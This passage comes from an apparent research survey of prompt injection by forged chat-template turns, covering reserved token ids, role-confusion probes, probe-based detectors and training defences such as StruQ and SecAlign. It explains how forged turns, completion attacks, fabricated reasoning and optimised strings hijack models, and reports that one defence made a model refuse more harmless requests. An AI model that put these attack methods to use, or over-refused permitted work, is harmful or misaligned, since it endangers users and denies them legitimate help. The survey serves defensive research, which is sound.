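The token's id mattered much more when Yang and colleagues added a warning to the system message that the user message was data to process and that the model should ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | No markers | Forged user turn, reserved ids | Forged user turn, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
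| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

The warning stopped nearly all the plain injections on Llama and Ministral, but it had almost no effect on forged turns with reserved ids. Adding safe encoding cut the success rate of those turns by about half on Llama and three quarters on Ministral. Averaged over the five models, the rate fell from 69.9% to 43.4%, a drop of 26.5 points, compared with 7.1 points without the warning. The success rate of forged tool results on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 53.4% to 0.7%.

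On Llama and Ministral, the encoder guards against forged turns that get past the warning, and the warning guards against instructions that the model would otherwise follow even from a user message. The warning was nearly sufficient by itself on Gemma but didn't work on gpt-oss-20b. An operator can't infer from one model's result whether combining the two defenses will work on another.

### An experiment that found no effect

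In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Zhan and colleagues on one of the same models. They had built an automatic search for template-like text that hijacks agents. To find out why it worked, they took attacks that succeeded on Qwen3-8B where a plain injection had failed, altered the markers, and measured the probability of the tool call the attacker wanted.

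| Change to the markers | Probability of the tool call |
|---|---|
| none | 100.00% |
| split into single characters | 99.99% |
| angle brackets replaced by HTML codes | 46.29% |
| brackets removed | 0.05% |
| whole template removed | 0.00% |

Splitting the markers, which removes their reserved ids but leaves the text unchanged, barely changed the probability. Changing the text had a large effect. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax rather than on particular special tokens.

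Zhan and colleagues argue that the measurement had reached its ceiling. They applied a similar measurement to their own Qwen3-8B cases, all of which started above 99%, and got almost the same result, a fall from 99.998% to 99.860%. But when they let the model generate its replies normally, splitting the markers into characters lowered the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probability itself fell from 95.52% to 55.72%. They also checked whether choosing only successful attacks could have hidden the effect, and found that this selection generally widened their own gaps.

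The ceiling explanation is convincing, but the two groups may not have measured the same thing. Deng and colleagues describe their measurement in two ways, as the probability of the target tool call and as the probability of the token that opens a tool call. Zhan and colleagues supplied the opening and measured the probability of the attacker's tool name. Supplying the opening skips the model's reasoning, as in their test of instruction tuning, and this probably removed some of the 54 points in addition to those lost to the ceiling.

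The original conclusion is also fairly accurate for Qwen3-8B in ordinary use, but it doesn't generalize to other models. A server with a safe encoder splits markers into the tokenizer's usual pieces, not into single characters. Splitting them this way lowered the attack's success on Qwen3-8B by only 8 points in the direct-harm cases, so most of the attack's effect on this model comes from the markers' text.

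### Reconciling the studies

The 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B gives the clearest comparison because both Zhan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested it. Zhan and colleagues' second forged block contains a false assistant reply followed by a user turn, the same structure as Yang and colleagues' forged user turn.

| Study | Attacker's text is in | Forgery | Reserved ids | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
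| Zhan and colleagues | a tool result | system turn | 98.2% | 39.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | a tool result | false reply, then user turn | 100.0% | 45.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | the user message | false reply, then user turn | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, with the warning | the user message | false reply, then user turn | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | the user message | system turn | 25.7% | 90.9% |

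The second and third rows have the same model and the same order of forged turns, so neither factor can explain why removing the ids reduced the attacker's success by 54.6 points in one row and 0.3 in the other.

A better explanation is where the instruction ends up if the forgery fails. In Yang and colleagues' test it is still in the user's message, which models normally follow, while in Zhan and colleagues' test it is in a tool result, the source that models are trained to give the least authority. A forged boundary adds little where the model would have followed the instruction anyway. The warning supports this explanation, because it lowers the authority of the user's message without changing the model, the task or the forgery, and the effect of the id rises from 0.3 to 48.3 points.

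The same account fits the forged tool results less well. On Qwen3.8-27B, a plain injection in the user's message succeeded 89.9% of the time. The forged tool result without reserved ids also left the instruction in the user's message, but it succeeded only 14.5% of the time. Perhaps the model recognised the text as an imitation tool result and treated the instruction inside it as data. If so, the words of a forgery can lower an instruction's authority as well as raise it.

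The injection's location doesn't explain all of the Llama results either. Llama followed plain injections at fairly similar rates in the two studies, 63.2% in the user's message and 51.6% in a tool result. Adding markers as ordinary text raised the first rate to almost 100% but lowered the second to about 40%. The tasks may account for this difference, since printing a fixed string is easier than choosing and calling a tool. The wording of the injected instructions also differed, and neither study varied the task or the wording alone.

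The results for the forged system turn are even harder to reconcile. Both teams put the instruction in a system turn and then opened a new user turn, but Llama obeyed 98.2% of the time as an agent and 25.7% of the time on the language tasks when the reserved ids were used. This is a guess, but an agent that receives a blank user message may look for something to do with its tools, while a model told to classify a text may go back to the text.

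The two studies agree better on Qwen models. Zhan and colleagues' second block succeeded about 94% of the time on Qwen3-8B with or without reserved ids, and the success rate of Yang and colleagues' forged user turn went from 100% to 98.0% on Qwen3.8-27B. But with Zhan and colleagues' third block, which ended with the start of an assistant reply, reserved ids made a difference of 18.8 points on Qwen3-8B. The arrangement of the forged turns therefore matters for Qwen, while on Llama the difference stayed between 55 and 62 points for all three blocks.

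Edelman and colleagues argue that forged turns can work well without reserved ids if the attacker constructs them properly. Their version used a longer fake conversation that ended in a fake tool result, so that the real closing marker fit the forged structure. They tested it on AgentDojo's office tasks and compared it with the same request from the real user, since a model may refuse some requests no matter who makes them.

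| Model | Request from the real user | Request in a forged turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |

Three of these four models treated the forged request almost like a genuine one. Edelman and colleagues state that the tool results could not contain reserved ids, although outsiders can't check this on hosted models. If this is correct, the identity gaps on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS are large partly because the forgery used on them was convincing only with its reserved ids, and a more careful forgery would lose less of its effect when an encoder removes them. Running Edelman and colleagues' attack on those three open models, first with the reserved ids and then without them, would test this.

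## Why models mistake who is speaking

A model could use the rule from the first section to recognise a forged turn that contains no reserved ids. It would find the latest genuine control token and read the role after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can follow this rule with just two layers.

Their construction works out whose message the model is replying to. It gives each position *j* in the stream a score and reads the role at the highest-scoring position:

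score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*n*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ + η*f*ⱼ)

- *n*ⱼ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", and 0 otherwise.
- *r*ⱼ is 1 if a genuine opening token comes just before it, and *f*ⱼ is 1 if an imitation does.
- κ favours recent text, β favours role names that follow an opening, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitations count.

Suppose a tool result contains an imitation marker followed by the word "user", and the model has just begun its reply at position 11. With κ = 1 and β = 22, the role names score as follows.

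| Role name | Position | Imitations ignored (η = 0) | Imitations count fully (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tool", after the genuine marker | 2 | 2 + 44 = 46 | 2 + 44 = 46 |
| "user", after the imitation | 6 | 6 + 22 = 28 | 6 + 44 = 50 |
| "model", opening the reply | 11 | 11 + 22 = 33 | 11 + 22 = 33 |

The model correctly scores "tool" highest when η is 0, but it scores "user" highest when η is 1, and the attack succeeds. In a conversation without imitations, *f* is 0 everywhere, so η has no effect on any score. Training on ordinary conversations therefore doesn't push η toward 0, the safe value.

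A model could also ignore the markers and infer the speaker from the content, since short requests usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools. This rule works on ordinary conversations too. Edelman and colleagues don't prove that real models learn any of these rules, but their argument explains how a model can label every training message correctly and still mislabel a forged one.

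### Measuring the role a model assigns

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside models for signs that they mistake who is speaking. They used a role probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's role from the model's activations. In ordinary conversations, the user's text has both user tags and a user's way of writing, so a probe trained on these conversations could learn to detect either one, and nobody could tell which it had learned.

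Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text for each model and making five copies of each, one wrapped in the tags for each role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The tags include everything the template needs to open or close a role, such as control tokens, role names and line breaks. Because the passages were the same for all five roles, the probe could learn only how the tags affect the activations. They also added random filler so that the passages appeared at similar positions under each role, and left the tag tokens out of the training data.

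For a token with activations *h*, the probe calculates a probability for each role *r*:

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ), summed over every role *s*

Training sets the weights *w* and *b*. The paper calls the probability of the user role "Userness" and the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness". CoT stands for chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

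The first test of the probe used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which included reasoning that gpt-oss-20b had written. The table shows how strongly the probe identified that text as reasoning.

| Tags around the text | Average CoTness |
|---|---|
| correct | 85% |
| none | 83% |
| wrong (the whole conversation in user tags) | 85% |

The reasoning scored only 2% for Userness when it was inside user tags. The probe had learned only from tags, yet its scores barely changed when the tags were missing or wrong. Text that reads like the model's reasoning seems to produce the same kind of activations as text in reasoning tags.

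That was a single conversation, so Ye and colleagues also took 200 real ones and put the users' messages inside tool tags, where a request that an attacker hides in a web page would also appear.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
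| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that untrusted text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

The position of text in the input can also affect who the model treats as the speaker. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% as system text. When the researchers moved the model's standard system message to position 100, with its correct tags, it scored about 5%. They suggest this is why system messages lose influence as they get longer. They tested position on only this model, and developers train models to handle system messages in different ways.

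### Role confusion and attack success

A probe reading matters for security only if it is related to how the model then behaves. Ye and colleagues added fabricated reasoning to harmful requests that six OpenAI models almost never answered otherwise. The models then complied about 60% of the time. When another model reworded the fabricated reasoning but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the rewording also cut the text's average CoTness, as measured by the probe, from 79% to 29%. The argument itself seems to have mattered little, since absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

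In another test, an agent summarising a web page came across a hidden command to upload a file of credentials to an outside server. Only the text around the command changed across the 1,000 attempts. Ye and colleagues measured the command's Userness before gpt-oss-20b wrote anything, then sorted the attempts by that score. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

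Some of the surrounding text explicitly attributed the command to the user, and such text might simply be more persuasive. But Userness is still strongly linked to success in a regression that controls for the claimed role. Its coefficient is 6.01, so a rise of ten percentage points in Userness goes with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

This makes Userness a good predictor, but it doesn't prove that Userness causes the obedience. The surrounding text could cause the obedience in some other way and raise Userness as a side effect. A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this on Llama-3.1-8B for the related question of whether the model follows the system message or the user when they conflict.

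Their best probe predicted the outcome with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the wording style. On four of the conflicts, the model followed the system message 13.2% of the time. Pushing its activations in the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6%. Pushing them in a direction averaged from four separate probes raised it to 53.0%. A probe can evidently predict a model's behaviour accurately without having found what drives it. Ye and colleagues' rewording test is better causal evidence than the 1,000 attempts, although rewording a text changes more than its apparent role.

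### Forged turns on hosted models

In the tests from the previous section, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed forged requests about as often as real ones, although by Edelman and colleagues' account the imitation markers never became reserved ids. The team expresses this comparison as a ratio:

injection-to-control ratio = success rate of the forged request / success rate of the same request from the real user

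For GPT-5.4, 47.8% divided by 49.8% is about 96%. A high ratio doesn't mean that most attacks succeed. Claude Opus 5 has the highest one, yet it carried out fewer than a third of the requests from either source. It means that the forgery gained nearly all of the user's authority, including any limits on it. (The ratio for Opus 5 is slightly above 100%, which is within the margin of error.)

Many of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark behind these ratios, look plainly malicious. The team also built a simpler test from 24 office and household tasks, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, and drew both the user's task and the attacker's task from them. In about a third of the possible cases, the attacker's task was a sensitive one, such as wiring money to an outside account.

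| Model | AgentDojo ratio | Success in the simpler test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 104% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 100% |

The models rank differently in the two tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant in the simpler test but had one of the highest ratios in AgentDojo, while Opus 4.8 showed the reverse. Neither result reliably predicts how a model will behave in another application.

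The attacker in these tests had an advantage that many real attackers lack, because Edelman and colleagues let the injected text enter the tool result exactly as written. AgentDojo normally formats tool results as YAML, which replaces some characters with codes, and many real tools do something similar. The researchers defend their choice by arguing that a model should be able to use the genuine control tokens however the text looks.

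They also tried the attack with line breaks and quotation marks escaped. GPT-5.4's ratio was 87% in YAML and 83% in JSON, another common format. Claude Opus 5 resisted the attack in YAML, but its ratio in JSON was 84%. Escaping can help, but operators can't rely on it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a very different impression. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. That benchmark takes its attacks from a public competition and counts irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying data. Edelman and colleagues mostly asked for things a real user might want, and designed the forgery to match the conversation's structure. A model can be good at spotting harmful requests but poor at telling who made a harmless-looking one.

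### Content cues and structural cues

The forged turns combined wording that sounded like a user with markers that looked like a template. To see which mattered more, Edelman and colleagues gave models a finished conversation and asked whether the message containing a particular snippet was a tool result. They compared the models' scores for "Yes" and "No", so the test needed no tools or harmful request.

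Researchers merged several real messages into one, without any imitation markers, to mislead models by content alone. A snippet might then sound like a user but belong to a tool result. They also filled every message with random web text, which doesn't indicate who is speaking, and put imitation markers inside to mislead models by structure alone.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on fake structure, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with content than with structure. These profiles are rough, because the exact wording of the question affected the results, and Edelman and colleagues warn that a model may use other cues in other settings.

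They then trained a tiny two-layer model to see how such habits develop. They first trained it mostly on text with no markers, plus some conversations with ordinary-text markers, and then on conversations with genuine control tokens. After this second stage, the model resisted fake structure, but misleading content fooled it. The last stage added misleading content with correct answers, as a developer might do to make a model resist injections. The model learned to resist misleading content but became vulnerable to fake structure, because it now relied on markers without distinguishing genuine ones from imitations. The combined attack worked both before and after the last stage.

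The same thing happened in a full-sized model. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist fake structure, then tested both on forgeries that neither had seen. The table shows how often each version identified the speaker correctly.

| Test | Original | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
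| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy perfectly handled new examples of the kind it had trained on, so it had learned more than a list of known attacks. But almost nothing carried over to the other kind. A developer who trains against persuasive text and sees the injection rate fall could still have a model that obeys any well-formed imitation of a turn. These results are a good reason to include both kinds in training and testing. The team didn't train a copy on both, so the results don't show how well that would work.

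### Does style dominate?

Ye and colleagues conclude that style dominates when it conflicts with tags, and that role boundaries don't exist in a model's internal representations. Edelman and colleagues conclude that different models rely on different mixtures of content and structure. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Ye and colleagues also count position and plain statements about the speaker as cues that an attacker can use. Edelman and colleagues leave out these cues when they summarise the earlier paper as saying that models judge roles by style alone.

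The evidence doesn't show that models lack internal boundaries between roles. A role probe finds one way tags change the activations. If style causes a similar change, the probe will confuse the two, but the model may still hold information elsewhere that tells them apart. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) trained probes to separate instructions from data, then tested them on examples that reversed the link between role and formatting. The best score was 0.924, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations clearly contained more than surface form, though formatting is only one part of style.

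Ye and colleagues also say that claiming a role in plain text has the same internal effect as the tag. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found otherwise in different models. The researchers trained a probe to recognise text that claimed authority, then tested it on genuine role positions. On Llama-3.3-70B it scored between 0.001 and 0.09, meaning it almost always gave the opposite of the right answer. On Qwen2.5-32B the score was perfect in layer 8 but only 0.02 by layer 63. The paper cautions that claims and genuine roles could still share some information. Even so, the two can't have had the same internal signature throughout these models.

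Behavioural evidence also suggests that models respond to genuine message boundaries. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 combinations. They kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how the instructions arrived. The first of two conflicting lines won between 72% and 95% of the time when both were in one message, but between 23% and 63% of the time when each had its own message.

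The models didn't use the boundaries as developers intend. When an operator's instruction in the system message conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later one in most cases, while gpt-oss usually followed the operator's when it acted on either. In tool-calling and file-writing tasks, models followed the operator's instruction less often in the real system (or developer) message than in a user message with a written label. The difference was between 6 and 49 percentage points in all 26 combinations.

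Balp-Straffon and colleagues isolated the effect of the role in a similar way. They measured how often a model followed the system message over the user's, then subtracted how often the model followed the same instruction when both instructions were in the user's message.

| Model | Effect of the system role (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
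| Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| two Llama models | −26 and −29 |

In gpt-oss-20b, the model on which Ye and colleagues did most of their work, the system role clearly counts for something. In both Llama models, it made the instruction less likely to win. (Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role in its template, which may explain its result.)

These experiments measure which instruction a model follows, while the role probes measure how it represents the text. A model could identify the system message correctly and follow the user anyway, so the behavioural results can't directly refute the probe readings. But they do make a mixture of cues the better general account, which also fits the identity gaps that Zhan and colleagues measured. Those gaps would be near zero in every model if only the wording mattered. "Style dominates" is still a fair description of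 the probe readings on four open models, which suggest that correct tags can have little effect on how a model represents persuasive text.

### Probes as run-time detectors

The software that runs a model always has a record of where each message came from, even if the model mistakes the source. If the software can also read which role the model has assigned to a passage, it can compare the two and stop when they disagree. Ye and colleagues raised this possibility but left it as an open question.

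Edelman and colleagues first asked the model who had sent a passage. This worked until they added a sentence to the attack telling the model to give a false answer. They then trained a probe to predict whether each token belonged to a tool result. The table shows how often each method flagged a tool result as containing someone else's text, over 1,000 conversations per condition.

| Tool result | Asking Gemma 4 31B | Asking Qwen3.5-27B | Probe, on either model |
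|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forged turn, plus the instruction to lie | 0% | 25% | 100% |

The probe's training data contained no attacks. It consisted of conversations with correct control tokens and roles but random tokens in place of the messages, so the probe couldn't learn anything from content. To score a whole tool result, the software takes the highest score of any token in it:

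score(message) = max *P*(not tool | *h*ₜ), over every token *t* in the message

Using the maximum token score keeps an attacker from hiding a forgery in a long page. If 20 tokens score 0.98 and the other 480 score 0.01, the average is only 0.05, but the maximum is 0.98. But a single misread token can cause a false alarm on a harmless document, and this is more likely when the document is long.

The probes caught over 99% of held-out forgeries and raised no false alarms on 2,156 clean runs. The test counted only forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, which is reasonable because the others do less harm. The clean set is small enough that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, or 1,400 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million tool results daily.

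Probes of the original design did worse, even when the team picked the best of more than 120 versions for each model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also tried that design as a detector and got scores between 0.631 and 0.822 on a Qwen and a Gemma model, again with 0.5 as chance. This test, which the paper calls exploratory, measured how much user messages resembled system text rather than how much tool results resembled user text. Edelman and colleagues credit their improvement to training on whole conversations instead of single messages.

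A role probe can't detect an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone. For example, the hidden sentence in a job applicant's CV could influence a model even if the model correctly represents it as part of a document. When a coding agent opens a saved chat log, the probe may well flag harmless passages that look like user and assistant turns. The tests used a fixed set of forgeries, and an attacker who can run an open model could search for text that fools the model without triggering the probe. The method also needs the model's activations, so customers of a hosted service have to rely on the provider to run it.

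According to the *System Card*, many Anthropic products already use some kind of probe to check tool results for signs of planted instructions before the model can respond to them. An Anthropic engineering article adds that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the probe scans files, web pages, command output and responses from external tools. The probe is part of "auto mode", which approves most of the agent's actions without asking the user. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic would turn this mode on for new sessions in most plans from 14 August.

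Anthropic also tested the probes against an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Setting | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning on | coding | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning off | coding | 0.41% | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | coding | 17.44% | 4.11% |
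| Claude Opus 5, reasoning on | computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning off | computer use | 0.39% | 0.43% |

In coding, the probes stopped between half and three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The results for computer use, where the model operates a screen directly, are less clear. The small rise in the last row is one extra success in 2,800 attempts, and in every Opus 5 computer-use test the successes came from a single scenario.

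These rates are much weaker than the 99% that Edelman and colleagues report, but they cover prompt injection in general and an attacker trained to find weaknesses. The probes may also work differently. Edelman and colleagues describe Anthropic's as linear probes that flag injected instructions, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the safeguard whether they read roles.

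## Training models to obey reserved delimiters

A probe detects a forged turn after the model has misread it. Developers can also make such misreadings less likely through training. Ordinary conversations don't teach a model to ignore imitation markers, so developers usually add injected instructions to the training data and train the model to answer as if they weren't there.

### StruQ's two channels

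*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) was the first fully worked-out proposal of this kind. The application supplies its instruction and the untrusted text as separate inputs. A front end made of ordinary software joins them with reserved delimiters, and the model is fine-tuned to follow only the instructions in the instruction part.

StruQ takes its prompt format from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model whose prompts have headings made of three hash marks, a word and a colon. StruQ replaces the pieces of these headings with five new tokens: one for the hash marks, one for the colon, and one each for the words "instruction", "input" and "response".

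A new token has no learned vector, and fine-tuning was too short to teach the model one from scratch. The team therefore gave each delimiter the vector of the text it replaced. The new token for "instruction", for example, started with the vector of the ordinary word, and fine-tuning then moved the two vectors apart. A developer could instead use one of the spare slots in many vocabularies, which avoids enlarging the embedding table. A spare slot's vector is also untrained, so it would probably need the same starting point. The developer would also have to add the slot's id to the list of ids that messages must never produce.

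Suppose an email assistant has the instruction "Is this email trying to sell me something? Answer yes or no." A salesperson ends an email with a forged response heading, the word "yes", a forged instruction heading and the command "Output no." This is a completion attack, which makes the original task look finished so that the model moves on to the attacker's task. StruQ is designed to defend against such attacks.

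1. The application passes the instruction and the email to the front end separately.
2. The front end deletes the spellings of the five delimiters and every pair of hash marks from the email. It repeats this until nothing changes, to catch nested delimiters. The forged headings keep their words but have only one hash mark left.
3. The front end places the genuine delimiters around the instruction and the email, and opens the response.
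4. The model receives the forged headings as ordinary text within the email. If the training has worked, it answers "yes".

The filter changes the email, which an encoder that never recognises delimiters would avoid.

The training data comes from a standard set of exercises, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a correct answer.

| Share of exercises | Change to the data | Answer the model learns |
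|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | the correct one |
| 25% | another exercise added at the end | the correct one for the original exercise |
| 25% | a fake reply and another exercise, each after a made-up delimiter | the correct one for the original exercise |

Training examples without data stay unchanged, so more than half of the training set contains no injections. The fake reply must differ from the correct answer, or the model learns to repeat its input. The injected examples come from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model can't identify them by their wording and has to rely on their position.

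### What StruQ achieved

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two 2023 models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with 208 tasks and an injected instruction to print "Hacked!". The undefended models used Alpaca's text headings, which an attacker could copy exactly.

| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with no markers | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Exact copies of the delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
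| Best near-copy | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Wording refined by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Gradient-optimised text | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The near-copies changed the number of hash marks, the capitals, the spacing or the spelling. In one version, the StruQ team replaced each heading word with the ordinary word whose vector was most similar, and this attack never worked against StruQ. That is encouraging because Zhan and colleagues found that a similar ordinary token could stand in for a control token on Llama-3.1-8B. But the StruQ team tried only a few fixed variants, while Zhan and colleagues searched for the best spelling.

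The last two attacks in the table, neither of which StruQ used in training, fit the injection to each task. The refined wording often tied the command to the user's request. For example, when the task was to give directions to Hollywood, the command was to print "hacked" to signal the model's arrival. The gradient-optimised attack, GCG, adds a string of apparent nonsense chosen using the model's weights.

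The reserved tokens contributed less to these results than the design suggests. The best completion attack succeeded only 1% of the time with reserved tokens, and the rate was the same when the team went back to text headings but kept the filter and the training. The advantage of reserved tokens is that software can reliably keep them out of untrusted text.

The training mattered more than the front end. Without the front end, the best of six kinds of attack succeeded 41% of the time on an ordinary model. Training on plain injections reduced this to 16%, on fake replies and delimiters to 3%, and on both to 0%. A variant that taught the model to reject any prompt with the wrong delimiters raised the best attack's success rate to 70%. Edelman and colleagues' fine-tuned models resisted only the kind of forgery they had trained on. StruQ's 0% result suggests that training on misleading content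 and fake structure together works, at least against fixed attacks.

### Penalising the attacker's answer

Sizhe Chen, StruQ's lead author, went on to lead SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign, DefensiveToken and SecPO, which all build on it. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ's training objective is incomplete. Let *x* be an input with an injection, *y*₊ the answer to the genuine instruction and *y*₋ the answer to the injected one. StruQ minimises

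loss = −log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*)

which only makes the good answer more likely. That would be enough for a model that chooses between two labels, because raising one lowers the other. A language model can give countless answers. Training could raise the good one from 5% to 40% at the expense of harmless alternatives and leave the attacker's answer at 10%.

SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let *d*(*x*) be the trained model's preference for the good answer, and *d*₀(*x*) the same quantity for the model before training:

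*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₋ | *x*)

loss = −log σ(β[*d*(*x*) − *d*₀(*x*)])

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. No one has to label the data, since the developer knows which instruction is genuine.

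The strongest attack tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 8% of the time. Across five models, optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) later found that SecAlign badly damages larger models' performance as agents. Its training always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In a conversation with a long system message, that instruction is often the user's request. One defended model returned an empty reply when asked to read a file and adjust a rent payment.

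Meta-SecAlign puts 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end. The other 10% are completion attacks, which have to come last. On Llama-3.3-70B, this raised the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. The success rate of the benchmark's attacks stayed low, at 1.9%.

The method also takes its training answers from the original model instead of an older dataset. The good answer is the model's reply to the clean input, and the bad one is its reply to the injected instruction alone. On SEP, a general test of instruction-following, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time when GPT-5 wrote the answers, compared with 4.0% when the original model did. Chen and colleagues think that some of the training on another model's answers goes toward learning that model's style.

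### From two channels to several roles

StruQ divides text only into instructions and data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* extends the training to the ranked roles of a chat application. Users are supposed to give instructions, so a model can't ignore everything below the top level. The paper trains it to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and to disregard those that don't. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

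For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, spread these across the roles, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that was impossible. They treated every instruction in a tool result as conflicting, so tool results, the lowest level, work much like StruQ's data channel.

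After the training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2022–23, improved on all the main security tests, by up to 63%. It also resisted some attacks that the training had left out, such as injections through tools other than web browsing. On two tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, it refused more harmless requests than before. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and includes the severity of a violation in the loss.

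### Learning only a few vectors

All of these methods change the model's weights, so every application that uses the model gets the defence, including those that never handle untrusted text. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) freeze the weights and train only the embeddings of five new tokens, about 20,000 numbers in total. A developer puts these tokens before the whole input when security matters and leaves them out otherwise.

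With *t* standing for the five vectors, the training minimises StruQ's loss:

loss = −log *p*(*y*₊ | *t*, *x*)

Using SecAlign's loss made the answers noticeably worse. Placing the five tokens at the end of the input stopped the attacks but cut the model's score for answer quality from 28.5% to 5.1%. The learned vectors are much larger than those of normal tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute values of the numbers in a defensive token's vector add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for a normal token.

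Against hand-written injections, DefensiveToken came close to the methods that retrain the model. The table shows how often GCG succeeded when the attacker knew the learned vectors. (StruQ and SecAlign used LoRA here.)

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign | DefensiveToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 10.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 59.4% |
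| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 65.4% | 64.9% | 73.6% |

SecAlign's large advantage over StruQ disappears on Falcon3 and Qwen2.5. Its earlier results were evidently not a reliable guide to other model families.

### Placing the vectors at the boundary

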